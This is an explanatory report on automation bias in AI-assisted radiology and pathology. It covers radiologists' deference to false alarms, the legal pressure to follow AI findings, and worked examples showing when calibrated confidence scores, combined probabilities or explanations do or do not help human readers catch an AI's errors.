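*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied false alarms from a commercial system that looks for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the system, which raised at least one false alarm on half of them. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the site of a false alarm was not an aneurysm. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI.

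The least experienced readers also gained the most from the software, finding 100% of the real aneurysms with it and 69% without it. But the researchers chose the scans based on what the software had flagged, correctly or not, so the experiment provides little evidence about aneurysms the software would miss.

Radiologists often overrule AI correctly. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. This count leaves out any wrong results that most of them accepted. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked an initial opinion from either an AI or a human. When the initial opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still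 lower with the AI as initial reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had lower specificity than the human readers at the chosen setting.

In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust advice.

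### Correct estimates overturned under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted how often pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was accurate on about half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for one kind of DNA sequencing.

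In the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, correcting their own error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Those 38 cases out of 560 give the study's automation bias rate of 7%. But in many of the 560, this error could not occur because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The risk when an AI contradicts an expert who is right must therefore be higher than 7%.

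However, some of the 38 changes may not have been caused by the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are imprecise, and an expert who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no repeat reading without AI to measure how often this happens.

For half of the images in each round, the experts had to answer within ten seconds. They abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the time limit (19 times each), but their errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be chance. The effect of time pressure is clearer across all the images, where experts moved further towards the AI's figure when time was limited. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the figure) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.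 More experienced experts moved less.

Even so, the AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

A radiologist might also follow an AI they doubt because disagreeing with it is legally risky. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists sent more healthy patients for scans when they thought the AI's result would stay on file (86.0%) than when they thought it would be deleted (80.5%). They also missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI result on record seems safer if a case goes to court. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them.

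Their fears may be realistic. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In a similar case about a missed lung cancer that the AI had found, 78.7% sided with the patient.

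Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants what share of the AI's "normal" results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third. A recorded confidence score might also affect how participants judge the radiologist, since overruling a finding scored 95% would probably look worse than overruling one scored 15%. Neither this experiment nor its follow-up tested that.

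Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in the follow-up, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result. The share was 53% if the radiologist had read the scan once before and once after, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion.

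The legal risk mostly encourages radiologists to follow alarms, because the AI's output may be used as evidence against someone who overrules a true alarm, while overruling a false one brings no benefit in court. Ordering another scan protects the radiologist but leaves the patient with the cost and worry. Liability is a weaker explanation for missed cancers, because a radiologist who orders a scan after the AI flags nothing runs little risk of being sued for missing something. The readers in the NHS experiment probably had other reasons for passing over unmarked tumours.

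Mock jurors' answers do not show what real juries or radiologists would do. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, and Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that AI leads doctors to order more defensive tests. However, Sánchez notes that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

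### How rare errors allow a net benefit

In July 2026 the journal *Radiology* published the NHS eye-tracking study and, a week later, a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane describes the two as pointing in opposite directions. Both results can be right, because an aid's overall effect depends on how often it is wrong.

Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI fails to mark. Let *g* be the gain in sensitivity on the cancers it marks, and *h* the loss on those it doesn't. The overall change in sensitivity is

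(1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *h*,

which is positive as long as *m* is below *g* / (*g* + *h*).

Suppose *h* is 32 percentage points, as in the NHS experiment, and *g* is 6 points. For every 1,000 women with cancer:

| Cancers the AI fails to mark | Extra cancers found among the marked | Cancers lost among the unmarked | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 16 | +41 |
| 10% | 54 | 32 | +22 |
| 20% | 48 | 64 | −16 |
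| 35% | 39 | 112 | −73 |

On these assumptions, the AI neither helps nor harms readers overall if it misses about 16% of cancers. In the NHS test set it missed 14 of 40 (35%), so readers would have done much worse with it. In a clinic where it missed 10%, they would do better with it, even though they would be just as easily misled.

The 6-point gain is an assumption, but reasonable for less experienced readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found overall gains in sensitivity of 4.7 points for junior trainees and 8.7 for senior ones. Fully qualified consultants gained only 2 points, which could have been due to chance. If *g* were 2 and *h* were still 32, the AI would do net harm once it missed more than about 6% of cancers. But experienced readers might lose less sensitivity on unmarked cancers, which would raise that limit.

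The calculation also assumes that people keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the first three months after AI became routine, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other changes during those months could explain the fall, but a lasting loss of skill would reduce the benefit of the aid.

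An AI can provide a net benefit even if people are poor at catching its errors. At a 10% miss rate, the reader and the AI together find 22 more cancers per 1,000 than the reader would alone, but the reader finds 32 fewer of the cancers the AI missed. Halving that loss would raise the net gain from 22 to 38. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch's suggestions for reducing automation bias include showing the probability of each AI output and making users feel accountable for their own decisions.

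## When can a confidence score help someone catch an AI's errors?

Showing the probability of each output, as Dratsch suggests, helps only if low scores point to outputs where a person can do better than the AI. A score can be perfectly calibrated without doing this. Showing why with a small example requires exact definitions of calibration and discrimination.

### Formulas for calibration and discrimination

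A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *c* that it takes,

P(correct | score = *c*) = *c*.

The left-hand side is the share of correct outputs among those scored *c*. Real scores usually miss this target, and the standard measure of how far they miss is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the outputs into bins with similar scores, find the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

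ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

Li and Steyvers adapted this formula to people by replacing the average score with the share of trials in which participants believed the AI was right. The adapted formula measured how well people's trust matched the AI's accuracy.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and attaches one of two scores to each answer.

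| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |

The AI is right 90% of the time and its ECE is zero. If the screen showed 99% and 90% instead, the ECE would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072.

The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the area under a curve. For each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that score above it. With a cut-off between the two scores here, 84% of the right answers (760 of 900) and 40% of the wrong ones (40 of 100) score above it. Joining that point to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.72. Changing the two scores to 99% and 90% would leave the area at 0.72, because the order of the answers stays the same.

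### The condition for benefit

Neither measure takes account of the person. Let *a*(*c*) be the AI's accuracy on items with score *c*, and *h*(*c*) the person's accuracy on the same items. If the person takes over all the items with that score, overall accuracy changes by

(share of items with score *c*) × (*h*(*c*) − *a*(*c*)).

A person who uses the score to choose between their own answer and the AI's can therefore do better than the AI only if, at some scores, they are right more often than it is. If the score is calibrated, the AI's accuracy at that score, *a*(*c*), equals *c*, so the displayed score is the accuracy the person has to exceed.

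Suppose the overseer accepts all 800 high-scoring answers, of which 760 are right, and judges the other 200 unaided. If the overseer is right on 75% of those 200, that adds 150 right answers and overall accuracy rises to 91%. If the overseer is right on only 60%, that adds 120 and accuracy falls to 88%, which is worse than accepting all of the AI's answers.

Whether a confidence score helps someone catch an AI's errors depends on how accurate the person is on items that are hard for the AI, and those are often hard for people too. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's scores were well calibrated, and participants who saw them followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final accuracy didn't improve. People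 were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so they didn't gain by relying on themselves at any level. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, likewise found that people working alone were less accurate than a language model even on the questions where it was least confident (28% against 38%).

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves a related result, that if either the person or the algorithm does better on every type of case, combining them cannot beat both. But the proof treats the combined result as a weighted average of the two, so it doesn't cover a person who overrules the AI selectively. Someone who would get only 60% of the low-scoring items right might overrule the AI on 30 of them, correcting 20 errors and introducing 10, which would also raise accuracy to 91%.

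Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for a person and an AI to do better together than either alone on yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, and the person never changes an answer on which the two agree, the pair does better if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI.

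Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven medical datasets in which clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians with AI did better than both the AI alone and unaided clinicians. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and most of their overrides were wrong. Radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer 440 times, and they were right in 202 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, while the AI alone scored 80%.

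In Campagner and colleagues' data, radiologists kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times, but abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three datasets show the same imbalance. These counts suggest that the clinicians overruled the AI too often, although Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A useful confidence score would have led these clinicians to accept the AI's answer more often.

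### Fewer errors caught with a calibrated score

An overseer may care more about catching the AI's errors than about overall accuracy. In the example there are 100 errors, 60 with low scores and 40 with high ones. Suppose that without scores the overseer checks every answer equally and catches 50 errors. With scores, they focus on the low-scoring answers and only glance at the rest, so they catch 70% of the low-scoring errors and 5% of the high-scoring ones, a total of 44.

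| | Caught among answers scored 70% | Caught among answers scored 95% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Scores shown | 42 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 44 |

The overseer catches fewer errors with a perfectly calibrated score than with no score, even though they are right to treat answers marked 95% as more reliable. They catch 12 more errors by checking low-scoring answers more closely, but miss 18 more by checking high-scoring answers less closely. To break even, they would have to catch 80% of the errors in low-scoring answers or 20% of those in high-scoring ones.

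Scores that better separated wrong answers from right ones would change the result. If 90 of the 100 errors had low scores, an overseer with the same habits would catch about 63. Scores also help more when the overseer has time to check only a fraction of the answers, as in the earlier example with 100 checks.

The number of errors caught also leaves out the right answers that an overseer wrongly rejects. Suppose the overseer rejects 5% of the right answers they check carefully, and every rejection reverses the answer. Checking all 1,000 answers corrects 50 errors but makes 45 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5. With scores, the overseer corrects 44 errors and makes only 7 of the 140 right answers in the low group wrong, for a net gain of 37. Displaying scores therefore reduces the number of errors caught but raises final accuracy from 90.5% to 93.7%.

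Showing the scores lets 6 more errors through but prevents 38 wrong rejections. Leaving aside the time spent, checking everything is therefore better only if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A missed cancer could well be that much more harmful than an unnecessary recall.

### Errors made with high confidence

Of the 56 errors that the overseer misses when scores are shown, 38 are marked 95%. The score can't help anyone find these 38, because 760 right answers are also marked 95%. Calibration only limits how common such errors are. Even in a calibrated system, one in twenty answers marked 95% is wrong, so a million of them would include about 50,000 errors.

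Poorly calibrated systems produce many more confident errors. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested small language models on reasoning questions in several languages. Even among the fifth of answers in which the models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong. A larger model corrected only 16% to 22% of these confident errors. Because the models were small, their error rates are weak evidence about leading systems. But with any system, an overseer needs to find the errors they can correct, and a score that predicts errors in general may not identify those. On the reasoning questions, the small models' confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which errors the larger model would fix.

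The same problem arises when the second judge is human. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong and most people were right on 8.9% of the questions, but using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the human one raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On the three tests of spotting deception, the AI's confidence was about as good as chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (an area under the curve of about 0.5).

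Confident errors can make up most of a model's mistakes. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 made 100 wrong predictions, 80 of them at the highest confidence level. An overseer who checked only the predictions with lower ratings would have found at most 20 of these errors. The top rating may still have been reliable, since a model that gives it to nearly every prediction will make most of its errors there.

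Some confident errors are apparently stable, so a test that disturbs the model slightly and checks whether its answer holds up would miss them. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) measured how much the internal states of three models moved under small perturbations, and found that confident wrong answers were not clearly more sensitive than confident right ones.

### Combining two opinions

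So far, the overseer has chosen between the AI's answer and their own. They could also combine the two probabilities, and this is easiest with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the two opinions rest on independent evidence, their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) add up:

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(person) + log-odds(AI) − log-odds(base rate).

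The base rate is how common the condition is before anyone looks at the case. Both opinions already include it, so the formula subtracts it once. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the base rate's log-odds are zero. If the person is then 70% sure of "yes" and the AI is 80% sure, the combined odds are 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, or about 90%. If the person is instead 70% sure of "no", the odds of "yes" are 4 ÷ 2.33 = 1.71, or 63%. The person should still side with the AI, but with much less confidence than the AI's 80%.

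Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones. Each flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70, so one flag raises the probability to only 6.5%, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

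"Independent" means that, once we know whether the patient is sick, knowing whether the doctor flagged the case doesn't help us predict whether the AI did. A doctor and an AI looking at the same X-ray may both react to the same harmless shadow. In the extreme case, the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor does. Its flag then adds no information, so the probability of disease stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who adds the log-odds will believe it is 83.1%.

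This double-counting can make an informative AI harmful. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging 10 independent measurements, each with an error variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 0.100. An AI reports the average of 5 measurements, 4 of which the person already has. Adding only the new measurement would cut the variance to 1/11, or 0.091. If the person treats all 15 as separate, the 4 shared ones get double weight and the variance rises to 0.102. The estimate is then slightly worse than it would have been without the AI, but the person believes its variance has fallen to 0.067.

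Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for using it badly. In their model, people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes these people less accurate, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. When overlap is high, the best option is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Real people probably allow for some of the overlap, which would reduce the penalty.

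No formula can correct for overlap using the two probabilities alone. Suppose the AI is 95% confident on 100 cases and wrong on 5, and the overseer disagrees with it on 8 of them. If all 5 errors are among those 8, the AI is right on only 3 of the disputed cases. If none are, it is right on all 8. The score is perfectly calibrated either way, but the overseer should usually trust their own judgment in the first situation and always defer to the AI in the second.

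*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules that turn two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that any such rule is less accurate than the worse of the two parties in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is more confident. The one exception is when a calibrated party is 100% certain, because no other opinion can then change the answer. Otherwise, to guarantee an improvement, designers need independent opinions or past data showing how often each party was right when the two disagreed.

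### When calibrated scores rule out the best decisions

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational person never becomes less willing to act because their own confidence or the AI's has gone up. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when both are 70% confident that treatment will help should also treat when both are 80% confident. The paper proves that in some situations every decision rule of this kind gives worse results than some other rule, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the patient's real chance of benefiting.

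The proof uses a grid with three levels of confidence for each party. The version below covers 600 patients. Each filled cell represents 100 of them and shows how many would benefit from treatment.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI score 40% | AI score 50% | AI score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the AI's score, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The best policy is to treat the patients in the three cells marked 80%, which is right for 480 of the 600 patients (80%). But under this policy, a highly confident doctor would have to treat patients scored 40% and turn away those scored 50%. Among rules under which higher confidence never leads to withholding treatment, the best one also treats this doctor's patients scored 50% and is right for 420 (70%). The doctor or the AI alone would be right for 360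 (60%), so the score still helps, but the doctor gets only half of the possible 20-point gain.

The AI's score is correct on average across all doctors, but not for doctors with a particular level of confidence. This can happen even if the AI makes perfect use of all its data, because the doctor may have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose adjusting the scores so that the chance of benefit never falls as the person's and the AI's confidence both rise, a property they call human-alignment. One way to do this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, a highly confident doctor would see 80%, 20% and 80% instead of 40%, 50% and 80%. The best policy would then be to treat everyone with a score above 50%. If the scores are only approximately aligned, the possible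 loss is at most proportional to the remaining alignment error.

The repair requires people to record their confidence before they see the AI's score, so the AI's advice can't come first. Designers also need enough past cases with known outcomes at every level of human confidence. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels, and it at least quadruples each time designers halve the permitted error.

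The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for them in existing data on four tasks. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities in photographs, the task where the scores came closest to alignment. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with an experiment on 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for all the main groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When their initial guess was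 not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group.

This supports the theory, although the groups also differed in the evidence they had. In the worst-aligned group, the cards misled players in the same direction as the AI's error, so the AI's score could do little to correct them. A fairer test of multicalibration compares this group with another that saw equally misleading cards but received multicalibrated scores. The second group made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. Multicalibration had roughly halved the largest alignment error, and the researchers expect finer adjustment to help more.

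Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a score. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with perfect alignment the best policy is a single cut-off on the AI's score for each level of the person's confidence. With 4 levels of human confidence and 100 possible scores, a person has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 400 combinations. The mathematical result assumes that the person finds out the correct answer after every decision, but a radiologist who clears a healthy-looking scan may not find out for years.

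## Does showing radiologists a score help them judge the aid?

Some radiology aids show a suspicion score for each area they mark, so that readers can take some marks more seriously than others. Readers with these aids have often done better than unaided readers, but the score may not have caused the improvement. It usually appeared with a mark, and researchers compared reading with both to reading with neither. To isolate the score's effect, they would have to give all readers the same marks and show the scores to only some of them.

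### Larger marks for more suspicious areas

Later versions of the ImageChecker drew larger marks on areas the software rated as more likely to be abnormal. Eight experienced British readers used one of these versions in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. They noted their own findings first, then looked at the marks and decided whether to recall each woman. The analysis covered 315 women with cancer and 861 healthy women.

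| Largest mark | Women with a correctly marked cancer who were recalled | Healthy women who were recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Small, for a mass | 17 of 24 (71%) | 14 of 275 (5%) |
| Large, for a mass | 49 of 52 (94%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| Small, for calcifications | 11 of 14 (79%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Large, for calcifications | 13 of 19 (68%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Readers recalled more women when the mark was large, except when it correctly marked calcifications in a woman with cancer. In those cases they recalled fewer when the mark was large, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

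The size of a mark was only modestly informative for masses. Among women with a mass mark, the mark was large for 68% of the correctly marked cancers and 42% of the healthy women. A large mark was a better sign of cancer for calcifications, where the figures were 58% and 13%, although only 11 healthy women had a large calcification mark.

These results can't separate the effect of the mark's size from the effect of the lesion's appearance. An area that the software rates as suspicious often looks suspicious to a radiologist too, who might have recalled the woman whatever the size of the mark. No group of readers saw the same marks drawn at a single size. An earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues has the same limitation. The software circled the marks it rated most likely to be malignant, and readers were more likely to act on those.

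### Scores on request

Radiologists miss some cancers that they see but judge harmless, and a computer's mark may not change their minds. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the marks on their screens. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski and colleagues, 2010) tested a system meant to help with interpretation instead of search. It hid every mark until the reader clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had found something there, the screen showed a malignancy rating and an outline coloured on a scale from yellow to red.

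Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms each read 120 cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases had a tumour that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The researchers measured the share of these cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over cut-offs at which the readers would recall at most 10% of the healthy women. They also calculated how well a weighted average of the reader's and the software's ratings of each finding would do.

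| Cancers located correctly | Without CAD | With ratings on request | By formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, and average reading time hardly changed, but most of the gain went to the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the ratings, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%. The formula would have raised that reader's result to 37.0% and improved the other three radiologists' results too. This suggests the radiologists could have gained more from the ratings than they did, although four people are too few to be sure.

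*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse et al., 2013) compared ordinary marks with a display that showed outlines and ratings only on request. The measure of accuracy was 0.57 both for unaided readers and with ordinary marks. It rose to 0.62 with the on-request display, a significant improvement over unaided reading. Marks alone therefore can't explain the benefit. However, the on-request display also hid false marks that readers hadn't asked about, which could have helped even without ratings. Testing outlines on request without ratings would have shown which change mattered.

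Hiding the marks also has a drawback, because a score on request can only help with a lesion that the reader has already noticed. In the experiment by Samulski and colleagues, the software had outlined 41 areas that contained cancer, counting each view of the breast separately. The average reader neither clicked on nor reported 5 of them, which ordinary marks would have pointed out.

### Probabilities without marks

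In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each possible finding. The AI did not mark the images, so the experiment measures the effect of showing probabilities alone, but not the effect of adding them to marks.

On average, seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. Seeing a probability made them more accurate when it was close to 0% or 100% and less accurate when it was in between. An uninformative probability would not make an ideal radiologist less accurate, because they could ignore it.

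Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double-counting in Amin and colleagues' model.

Giving an AI's score too little weight can lead a radiologist to miss a finding. Suppose a finding is present in half of all cases, a radiologist puts its probability at 30%, and an AI puts it at 90%. If their evidence is independent, adding the log-odds gives a combined probability of 79%. A radiologist who gives the AI's log-odds half the weight they deserve will arrive at 56%. If the cut-off for reporting were 60%, this radiologist would not report a finding that they should have.

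Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI. This result is evidence against the idea that a displayed score always makes experts defer, because these radiologists could have done better by following the AI more closely, at least when it was confident.

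### Scores beside marks in current systems

Radiologists moved strongly towards the AI in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three Swedish radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. At least two of them judged each case, first without AI and six weeks later with it. During the AI-assisted reading, the screen showed an overall score for each breast and marked any area that scored 10 or more out of 100. The radiologists could also see whether the overall result was above 40, the cut-off for a positive AI reading.

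| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. But they recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610. The AI alone would have made 625. The radiologists' average time to a decision fell from 21 seconds to 13 for the two readings of each case.

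In the individual readings, before any discussion, radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one 6 times. They were right to drop it in 111 of the 168 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. Most of the changes involved lesions the radiologist had rated as only mildly suspicious. Radiologists rarely dropped a finding they had rated as highly suspicious.

Part of the lost sensitivity probably comes from the unusual mix of cases. The researchers had chosen the cut-off of 40 for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but the same score corresponds to a higher risk when half the women have cancer. Suppose the appearance of a mammogram doubles the estimated odds that a woman has cancer. Her risk is about 1% if 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, but 67% if half of them do. The AI gives the image the same score in both settings, and nobody had told the radiologists what share of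 the women had cancer.

The study compared reading with all of the AI's output to reading with none of it, so the scores might have added nothing to the effect of the marks and the positive or negative result. The NHS experiment by Taib and colleagues, where the marks also carried scores, has the same limitation. Its readers missed more of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie, the system marked an area only if it scored at least 10 out of 100, so a tumour that scored 9 looked the same on the screen as tissue that scored 0.

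The scores may have been more useful for dismissing false marks. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI drew two marks scored 35% and one scored 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area for recall when reading without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, which could help explain why specificity rose on the falsely marked cases. However, Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI, so they may not have known how seriously to take a score of 35%.

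The more favourable eye-tracking experiment, in which 12 radiologists' area under the curve rose with AI, also displayed scores. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* shows an example from that experiment, with scores of 80 or more in red and intermediate ones in yellow. The two experiments used different cases and AI systems, and neither included a version of the display without scores, so the better result in one of them is not evidence that scores help.

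Words such as "high confidence" can be even harder to interpret than numbers. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) describes an AI that classified lung nodules as benign or malignant and displayed its confidence as a percentage with an icon for high, medium or low. A "high confidence" malignant result had a 38% chance of being right, while a "low confidence" benign result had a 94% chance. The icons ranked malignant and benign results separately, so using them to compare one kind with the other would badly mislead a radiologist. The radiologists also saw marks and classifications, so the study can't isolate the effect of displaying confidence either.

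### Explanations and warnings instead of scores

If radiologists need a reason to question an AI's result, an explanation might work as well as a score. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 92 radiologists, who graded both breasts on 15 mammograms. They could click to see a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists graded 78% of the breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, a gap similar to the one Dratsch and colleagues found.

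In one part of the experiment, one group of radiologists could see only the suggestion, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. A radiologist had drawn the heatmaps, coloring tissue green, yellow or red for no, low or high probability of malignancy. The three groups made similar errors. In the other part, the researchers showed videos about the benefits of AI, its pitfalls or both, and these made no significant difference either.

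The heatmaps showed a level of suspicion for each area, but nobody saw a score for how likely the suggested category was to be right, so the experiment doesn't test a confidence score. It suggests that people may ignore extra information if it takes effort to use. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the feature chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

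The lack of a difference is weak evidence that explanations don't work, because the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups. Heatmaps did seem to reduce over-reliance in the Milan experiment reported by AuntMinnieEurope, though practice may explain part of the reduction.

Another approach is to tell people before they start that the aid makes mistakes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 people who had no medical training. They learned to recognise tumours from a few examples and then looked for tumours on mammograms. When there was a tumour, the aid's red box surrounded it 60% of the time, was in the wrong place 20% of the time, and was missing the other 20%.

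In the first experiment, one group read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, while the other read that they could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes. They told the other group that the boxes were often wrong and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them." When the box was in the wrong place, the group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer tumours and raised fewer false alarms than the other group. It found just as many of the correctly marked tumours, so the boxes apparently influenced it despite the instruction.

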